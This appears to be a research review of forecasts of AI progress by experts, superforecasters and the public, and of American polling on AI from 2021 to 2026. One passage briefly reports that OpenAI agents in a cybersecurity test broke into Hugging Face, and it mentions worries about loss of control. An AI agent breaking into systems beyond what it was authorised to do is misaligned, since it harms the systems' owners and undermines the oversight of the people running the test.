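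Experts and the public make similar forecasts for the near future but differ more on later dates. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the experts' median forecast was 4 points above the public's for the end of 2025, 17 points above for 2027 and 25 points above for 2030. For 2027, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of sales than the experts did (2.5% against 1.6%), but for 2040 it expected a smaller share. The experts seem to expect progress to build on itself, while the public's forecasts rise more evenly.

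Forecasts about software tasks depend heavily on how the question is asked. When wave 8 opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast was that it would double to 3 hours by the end of the year, then take about another decade to reach 8 hours, which is less than one and a half further doublings. The experts' forecasts also imply a sharp slowdown, though a milder one. Experts and the public differ by seven years on when the record will reach 8 hours, but by only 24 minutes on what it will be at the end of the year, although both questions concern the same trend. People may find it easier to extend a line on a chart by a few months than to name the year it will cross a distant threshold.

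The superforecasters' answers help to explain the gap. Most superforecasters have no career stake in AI, yet Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their forecasts and the experts' in 69% of cases, so people evidently don't need to work in AI to expect a lot from it. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress, most of all on driverless taxis. Superforecasters also spent three times as long on each survey as the public did, and they are used to reasoning from trends.

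The comparison between types of expert also gives little sign that self-interest inflated forecasts. If it had, company employees should have expected faster progress than economists or policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on every forecast and found significant differences in 32 of 408 cases, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The groups were small, however, so the comparison could easily have missed modest differences.

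Carelessness among the public doesn't explain much either. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for part of the public sample, and these were only weakly related to people's AI forecasts. The more accurate people tended to expect slower progress on mathematics, drugs, electricity and driverless taxis.

Since 2025, experts and superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's importance, while the public's have barely changed. The institute measures these expectations with the statistician Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, is comparable to the rise of humans. Participants divided 100% probability among the levels for AI's impact by 2040,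 and the table gives the average expected level among people who answered both waves.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between the average answers of experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Most individuals stayed close to their earlier answers, though 15% of participants raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by that much. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which was already the most common answer among experts.

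### What has happened since

AI has improved faster in mathematics than any of the groups expected. On the original FrontierMath problems, which span three tiers of difficulty, the best score was 19% when the first wave began. The median expert forecast 31% for the end of 2025, and the median member of the public 27%. By November 2025 the record was 29%, halfway between the two forecasts. Since a record can only rise, the expert forecast would be at least as close as the public's at the end of the year.

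The experts forecast a score of 55% for the end of 2027, and the public forecast 38%. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, a later set of much harder problems. A model with that score almost certainly solves more than 90% of the original problems. If so, the experts' forecast for 2027 was at least 35 points too low and the public's at least 52. The 17-point gap between the two forecasts was about half the experts' own error. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more even for 2030.

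The panel also underestimated how soon AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey that closed in mid-September 2025, when mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve a problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI.

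The institute describes the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public on this question as largely similar, so neither experts nor the public were clearly more accurate. If the proof counts, a forecast of 10% for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better. That is far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The 60% forecast for 2040 gets 0.16. A single event can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But nine in ten experts put the chance for 2027 at about 45% or less.

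In their written reasons, optimists often cited a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be the Navier-Stokes equation. They were right to expect a solution soon, but it came on a different problem. One optimist did name the Riemann hypothesis as especially well suited to exploration with AI. Pessimists argued that the problems needed new concepts, which systems trained on existing text could not supply. One of them, a mathematician, wrote that AI of that generation did not seem able to do such creative work "at all".

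Some pessimists had a different reason, the rules for counting a solution, and they may yet score well. A solution counts only if the Clay institute credibly reports it. If people did part of the work, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Clay's rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding a prize, and for the only problem solved before 2026 the wait was more than seven years. The question requires only a report, not a prize, but if the report is slow, the 2027 forecast could still resolve as "no".

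AI performance on software tasks passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. On 8 May 2026, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the record rises above about 3 hours and 27 minutes by the end of the year, superforecasters will have made the closest forecast of any group.

The forecasts for 8-hour tasks also look late. Murphy and colleagues think time horizons have probably been growing by a factor of 4 to 10 a year. At the slower rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach 8 hours around January 2027. By late 2026 the strongest AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although they may have succeeded less than 80% of the time. Unless progress slows abruptly, 2028 will be the closest forecast, 2030 will be too late, and 2037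 will be too late by about a decade.

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every technology.

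Forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a separate survey about several AI tests. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two others. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents failed to extend existing trends and others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores.

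The leaders of AI companies made bolder predictions than almost anyone on the panel. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. Progress in mathematics has been closer to the company's forecast than to the median expert's. Other predictions were too early. Anthropic's chief executive forecast that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, which one expert on the panel called "a fantastic dud". In October 2026, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that AI had reached that share at Anthropic. That was about a year later than forecast, and at only one company.

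These checks mostly concern mathematics and software, where answers are easy to verify and progress has been fastest. Questions about drugs, driverless taxis and the use of AI at work will be settled later. The lower forecasts could prove more accurate on those questions, since people have repeatedly expected self-driving cars to arrive sooner than they did.

### The disputed scenario question

One result in LEAP's first report appeared to show that the public expected faster progress than the experts did. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere. In the rapid scenario,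 it surpasses the best people at most things, writes prize-worthy novels and shortens years of research to months or days. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the average member of the public gave it 26%.

The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A respondent would answer "30%" whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of panelists would choose the slow scenario.

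A small calculation shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, they expect 80% of panelists to call it rapid. If it doesn't, they expect 15% to call it rapid anyway, because people will disagree about what they are seeing. The share of votes they should predict is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

This is more than double their probability of rapid progress. The two numbers are certain to match only if every panelist would correctly identify each scenario when it happened, and experts already disagree about what current systems can do.

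By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the project, has the same correction. According to a comment there, a blogger called titotal raised the problem with the institute. The corrected result compares the public's and experts' guesses about a future vote among experts, which differ by three points, so it is not evidence that the public expects faster progress than experts do.

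The post also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one assumes considerable progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and participants could not choose stagnation. Labelling such a future "slow" might push people's answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. The author added that some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. After the advances of 2026, that scenario looks much less ambitious, at least for software and mathematics, but the wording may still have affected answers in 2025. Measuring that effect would have required giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

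How a question is asked can greatly change the forecast. The post cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. LEAP's questions about test scores and market shares are less prone to this problem because participants see past figures in the same units.

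### Why LEAP's public is more positive than Pew's

Wave 8 also included a question very similar to one of Pew's, about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In LEAP's public sample, 42.0% expected a positive effect, compared with 17% in Pew's. Among experts, the shares were almost the same, at 57.5% in LEAP and 56% in Pew. The expert-public gap is therefore about 16 points in LEAP and 39 in Pew, and nearly all of that difference comes from the public samples' answers.

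Different answer options could explain part of it. About half of Pew's public expected balanced effects or were unsure. If Pew had offered neither answer, and those people had divided in the same way as the 17% who were positive and the 35% who were negative, the positive share would have been

17 / (17 + 35) ≈ 33%

That is still 9 points below LEAP's figure. The experts' answers suggest that the answer options mattered less than this calculation implies. The same calculation for Pew's experts gives 79%, so if LEAP's options had pushed undecided people to pick a side, far more than 57.5% of its experts should have been positive. This argument isn't conclusive, because LEAP has more policy researchers, who may be more pessimistic than the conference authors in Pew's survey.

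The surveys were also 20 months apart. The timing could explain the difference only if the American public had become much more positive about AI between August 2024 and spring 2026 while experts did not change their views. Loakman and Lin's small, mostly European survey from 2025 shows no sign of such a change.

The difference most likely comes from the samples. Pew recruits its panel at random, while LEAP's public sample consists of people who signed up for online studies and had already completed long ones. Weighting matches them to the country by age, income and party, but the sample still leaves out people who would never sign up. By the spring of 2026, many LEAP participants had also spent months answering detailed questions about AI, which may have changed their views. Asking both samples the same question in the same week would show how much the sample matters. Until someone does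 so, Pew's 17% is the better estimate of what Americans thought in 2024.

Other answers in wave 8 vary by topic, as Pew's did. AI was expected to make people better at solving problems by 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public, and better at making difficult decisions by 58.3% and 36.9%. About two thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, whereas Pew had found the public considerably more worried about this than experts. Superforecasters were less worried about relationships (50.9%) and the most positive about AI's overall effect (69.8%).

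LEAP's forecasts from the public come from the same sample, so they may not represent the country either. If people who avoid online studies also expect less from AI, the true gap between expert and public forecasts is wider than LEAP reports.

### Forecasts of growth and work

Experts and the public give similar forecasts for the economy. For the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group forecast annual economic growth of 2.5% by 2030, slightly above the usual government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. Every group also expected a small fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are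 looking for one, in line with an ageing population.

Respondents gave these modest forecasts even though they expected AI to keep advancing. Karger and colleagues reused the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios but asked directly for the probability of each, which avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Their reasons for expecting little change in growth included slow adoption by businesses, shortages of infrastructure, an ageing workforce and the decades that earlier technologies took to affect the economy. However, the two studies share several authors, and the objection that even the slow scenario assumes a lot applies to both.

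Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen if the rapid scenario came true. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. Growth of 3.5% for 25 years would make the economy about 2.4 times as large, compared with 1.5 times at 1.7%. The economists also expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the United States had similar growth after the Second World War and similar participation before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

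People within each group disagreed with one another far more than the groups did on average. Knowing that someone is an economist or a layperson therefore says little about the growth they expect. To find where the disagreement comes from, it helps to see an overall growth forecast as a weighted average:

expected growth = *p*(slow) × *g*(slow) + *p*(moderate) × *g*(moderate) + *p*(rapid) × *g*(rapid)

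Each *p* is the chance of a scenario and each *g* is the growth it would bring. Two people's forecasts can differ because they expect different progress in AI (*p*) or different growth from the same progress (*g*). Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run growth came from *g*. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore resolve only a small part of that disagreement.

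The groups in LEAP also made similar forecasts about employment. None of them generally expected significant losses of blue-collar or service jobs by 2030, and the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the earlier trend. In Pew's survey, by contrast, the public was 25 points more likely than experts to say that AI would lead to fewer jobs. Pew asked about the next 20 years and gave no figures, while LEAP asked about the next few years and showed people recent employment data. The public may be pessimistic about a later period, or may be less pessimistic when asked to give a number. LEAP's more favourable public sample could also explain the difference.

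Economists and the general public had the same median growth forecasts but differed on policy. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and 13.7% a government job guarantee. The public supported both the targeted measures and the broad ones. The median growth forecasts can't explain why the public wants more. Economists may expect a job guarantee to do more damage to the economy, or the public may care more about protecting people who lose their work. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents how each policy would affect growth and participation. Comparing those answers with support for the policies would help separate the two explanations.

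## American opinion of AI from 2021 to 2026

LEAP's 2026 survey found a more positive public than Pew's 2024 survey, but Pew's later polls make it very unlikely that this is because Americans warmed to AI in between. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one. In 2024, when Pew asked about the effect on the United States, the figures were 17% and 35%.

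### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, overall and by age, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The last column shows the percentage of all adults who were more excited.

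| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | More excited (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 15 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 9 |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when concern grew by 13 to 16 points in every age group. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the excited share fell by five. Pew worded the question differently in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026), but that can't explain a rise that began later.

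The overall figure has hardly changed since 2023, but only because opposite changes in two age groups offset each other. Concern among adults under 30 rose 13 points, from 42% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64 it fell 12 points, from 59% to 47%, a change that McClain and Park do not discuss. If each age group had about 500 respondents, chance could produce a difference of about 8 points between two surveys. Both three-year changes are larger than that, but the rise among adults under 30 from 2025 to 2026 is about that size.

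New members of the age group can't account for the change among the young. Over three years, about a quarter of the people aged 18 to 29 turn 30, and new adults take their place. If everyone else had stayed at 42%, the share of concerned newcomers, *x*, would have to satisfy

0.75 × 42% + 0.25 × *x* = 55%

which gives *x* = 94%. It is far more likely that many young adults changed their minds.

### Why "more harm than good" is 39% in one poll and 53% in another

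Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have instead asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). That returned it nearly to its 2023 level, which agrees with Pew's results, which were also flat over the same three years. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly grew for two years to 31%, then fell to 27%.

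Quinnipiac University's polls give a higher figure. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. A second Quinnipiac release with the same main title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the harm figure at 53% in September, a change well within the margin of error.

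The results differ mainly because Quinnipiac offers no middle answer. Respondents can choose "more good than harm" or "more harm than good", or decline to answer. In Gallup's poll, 52% chose "equal amounts". Two other 2026 surveys that offered a middle answer also found that about 40% of respondents were negative, including one by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

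| Survey (2026) | What people judged | Middle answer offered | Harmful or negative (%) | Good or positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Their own daily lives | No | 53 | 34 |
| Gallup | AI in general | Yes | 39 | 9 |
| Pew, February | Society, next 20 years | Yes | 40 | 16 |
| Annenberg, June–July | United States, next 10 years | Yes | 39 | 18 |
| Pew, February | Themselves, next 20 years | Yes | 31 | 23 |

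Quinnipiac's question about daily life should have produced a lower harm figure than Gallup's, because Pew's respondents were less negative about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. The closest match to Quinnipiac's question is Pew's about personal impact, where 27% expected equally good and bad effects and 19% were unsure. Pew's result would match Quinnipiac's if 22 points of this combined 46% moved to "harm" and 11 to "good", leaving 13% without an opinion. So when people in this group have to pick a side, about twice as many may pick harm as good.

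Differences between the samples probably matter little. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random phone numbers, while Gallup, Pew and Annenberg use probability panels. People usually give more favourable answers to a live interviewer, which would lower Quinnipiac's harm figure.

Quinnipiac and Gallup agree more closely on the trend than on the level. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, 38% expected more good than harm and 18% had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62% by March 2026. Gallup also found an 8-point rise between 2025 and 2026.

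Pew's measure rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, likely in part because it doesn't change when people who are already more concerned than excited come to feel more strongly. Strong feelings do seem to have grown. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which uses an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults, reports that the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026.

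### Young adults

In Gallup's polling, opinion of AI among adults under 30 began to worsen a year before national opinion did. The share of these younger adults who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

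Young adults are now the most negative age group on AI's effect on society. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of adults under 30 in Pew's February survey expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Part of this difference arises because more of the oldest group were unsure (21%, compared with 8% of the youngest). If unsure respondents are excluded, the negative shares are about 52% and 44%, and the difference shrinks from 13 points to 8.

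On some questions, older Americans are more worried about AI than younger ones. In Pew's June survey, the oldest adults were slightly more likely to be more concerned than excited. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 39% of baby boomers were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 35% of people born between 1997 and 2008. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, puts concern at 73% among voters 65 and over and 41% among those under 35. Younger people may be more convinced that AI will make life worse, even if older people worry about it more in the abstract.

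None of these polls can show why young adults turned against AI. Over the same period, young adults became more likely to expect job losses, which fits their stage of life. Some also complain about the tools themselves. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 said using chatbots hurt their creativity, and 25% said it helped. Among people aged 50 to 64, only 7% said it hurt and 20% said it helped.

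### Pace, control and trust in autumn 2026

In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow". The 2,140 respondents came from NORC's probability panel (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

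More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which cites a Quinnipiac poll published on 18 September. The poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47% of respondents, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Even this stricter option is a conditional pause, so choosing it does not mean rejecting AI permanently.

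About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. A similar share said the same about protecting workers, about half about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These differences show that respondents distinguished between the goals. But hardly anyone would tell a pollster that human control doesn't matter, and the question included no trade-offs.

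In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. However, slower development is not a drawback for the many people who already think AI is moving too fast. More people might mind falling behind countries like China, but in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of such countries.

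People also want humans involved in particular decisions. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Quinnipiac asked in March who should read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on the human alone, and 81% on both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes this to a lack of trust. But wanting both can also be sensible, since a less accurate reader may still catch some of a more accurate one's mistakes.

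Distrust of AI companies is widespread. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none at all. When Pew asked about confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, a smaller share, 59%, had little or none in both 2024 and 2026. Yet people who want the government to restrain the companies don't expect it to do so well. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026.

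*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey to examine how trust relates to support for regulation. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing or banning it, as were people who trusted the government more. People who trusted AI companies and their technology were less likely to favour these measures. Distrust of companies may therefore increase demand for regulation while distrust of government reduces it, although a survey taken at one time cannot show which attitude came first.

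### Why use grew while opinion soured

Americans took up AI quickly during these years. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew changed the question in between, so the exact increase is uncertain, but other pollsters also found rapid growth. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, and the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38%. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in under a year.

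If familiarity brought acceptance, opinion of AI should have improved. In the Annenberg survey, people who use AI more have a higher opinion of it, which at first sight supports the claim that familiarity brings acceptance. Annenberg classed people as non-users if they had not used AI in the past month, light users if they had used it up to "a few times", and heavy users if they had used it "many times" or almost every day. The table shows the percentage of each group who chose each answer. All effects are those expected over the next ten years. The figures are from June and July 2026, except those on medical research, which are from February and March.

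| Answer | Non-users (%) | Light users (%) | Heavy users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on medical research | 31 | 52 | 72 |
| Positive effect on education and skills | 14 | 23 | 44 |
| Positive effect on the United States | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| Negative effect on the United States | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Negative effect on the accuracy of online news | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Negative effect on privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
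| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |

Heavy users of AI are much more likely than non-users to expect benefits, but just as likely to expect harm to privacy, and most of them want more regulation. AI experts differed from the public in a similar way in Pew's 2024 surveys, so their greater use of AI may explain part of the expert-public gap. It can't explain all of it, because heavy users are evenly divided on whether AI will be good or bad for the country, while most of Pew's experts expected a positive effect.

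Wider use would not have improved national opinion by much even if it caused the whole difference between the groups. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of non-users expected a negative effect on the country, compared with about 35% of light and heavy users combined. If using AI changed people's views by that much, the 16-point rise in chatbot use that Pew found would reduce the national negative share by only

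0.16 × (54 − 35) ≈ 3 points

A fairly small opposing influence, such as distrust of companies or fear for jobs, would be enough to cancel this. Experience with AI may therefore still affect opinion, even though opinion has worsened as use has grown.

Use probably does not cause the whole difference, however, because people who like AI are more likely to take it up and keep using it. There is a hint of this sorting in the two Annenberg waves, whose respondents were mostly the same people. Between spring and summer, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. Non-users became more negative about AI's effect on the country (from 46% to 54%) and light users became less negative (from 47% to 40%), while the national figure hardly changed. This would happen if dissatisfied light users became non-users. But each wave included only about 200 to 250 non-users, so the change could also be due to chance.

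Daily AI use in the Annenberg survey fell from 22% to 16%, which is surprising because other surveys had found steady growth. School and university holidays could explain some of the fall among adults under 30 (from 25% to 14%), but not the fall among people over 65 (from 17% to 11%). Annenberg could test the familiarity claim directly by comparing how opinions changed among people who started using AI, people who stopped and people who did neither, but its published results do not include this comparison.

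Age also complicates the claim. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66%), but those aged 30 to 49 are almost as likely to use them (61%) and slightly more likely to use them daily (34% versus 31%). Yet only 39% of the older group expected AI to harm society, compared with 48% of the younger group, so something other than the amount of use must explain the difference.

Knowing more about AI seems to increase both hope and worry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were at least somewhat excited about it, compared with 12% of those who knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to be very concerned (50%, compared with 31%). Respondents rated their own knowledge, and those ratings may be inaccurate. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether each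 of 12 statements about AI was accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for respondents as a whole.

Many people also find AI personally useful without approving of its wider effects. They may, for example, expect it to spread false information or weaken privacy. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since about half of adults used chatbots, roughly three in five users said chatbots helped.

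Some AI use is not a free choice. According to Rutgers, 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear even when nobody asks for them. Rising use therefore shows that people are willing to use AI under present conditions, but it is weak evidence that they welcome it.

### Did incidents in the news change opinion?

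The risk of AI escaping human control received much more attention in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR published an investigation in August. By September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders describe loss of control as an increasingly pressing concern, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents.

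The survey dates don't support that conclusion. Quinnipiac's harm figure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before the break-in, and was 2 points lower after it. A Pew survey that ended on 28 June found that most young adults were concerned. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was 63% in Pew's February survey and 71% in a 9–11 May poll (YouGov, 2026), compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll.

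Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured such a pause in the summer of 2025, while 16% opposed it.

These comparisons can't rule out a small or short-lived effect. Two Quinnipiac polls with margins of error of about 3.3 points each could miss a real change of 4 or 5 points, and a rise in worry in July could have faded by late September. The incidents may also have changed what people fear without changing how many are afraid. In September, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result for the same question to show whether the news raised that figure.

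The larger rise in 2023 matches the timing of AI news more closely. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before Pew's December survey, and concern had jumped by the following August. During those eight months, chatbots also came into widespread public use, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and the press covered AI heavily. Pew ran no survey in between, so it is impossible to tell which of these mattered most.

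Opinion can move within months when an issue becomes local and political. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% in spring 2026 to 61% in summer. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average increase was 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly over the same period.

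### Party and sex

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the shares were almost level at 50% and 51%, according to a Pew text republished as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Confidence in the government to regulate AI changed even more. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The most likely reason is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025, so these answers may reflect feelings about the president as much as about AI.

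Democrats and Republicans may also be starting to disagree about whether AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans did. President Trump had spoken against slowing AI development, which could have persuaded some Republicans, but the difference could also come from the pollsters' different samples and answer options. Most Democrats and Republicans still want strict regulation (62% and 57% in the Rutgers survey).

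Women remain more worried about AI than men are. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, while 31% of women and 40% of men were at least somewhat excited. Women were also less likely to think they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time (17%, compared with 24% of men), which may partly explain their greater concern.

### How firmly people hold these opinions

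Annenberg's repeated interviews give the best measure of how stable individual opinions are. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers on AI's effect on the United States was 0.64, so the spring answers account for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the summer ones. Many people evidently changed their answers in four months, even though the national figures barely moved.

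Some of this inconsistency comes from people wavering between neighbouring options, such as "somewhat negative" and "very negative", rather than from weak opinions. Even people's reports of their own recent use of AI had a correlation of only 0.66, partly because some had changed their habits. Their expectations of AI were about as stable as these reports. Opinions on local data centres were less stable, at 0.55.

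Support for a particular AI policy depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% of voters supported a ban on local data centres, but only 38% did when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative. Just 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules and benefits from showing that voters prefer them to a ban or no rules, but Quinnipiac and CBS found a similar preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Americans seem fairly settled in wanting some restraint on AI, but much less so on what form it should take.

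## How attitudes to AI differ between countries

In Pew's international surveys, Americans are among the people most worried about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares 25 countries, using Pew's American panel and nationally representative surveys of 28,333 adults elsewhere. The surveys used the same question about concern and excitement that Pew has asked Americans since 2021. The table shows five of the countries and the median of all 25. Pew did not survey China.

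| Country (2025) | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) | Have heard a lot about AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 | 47 |
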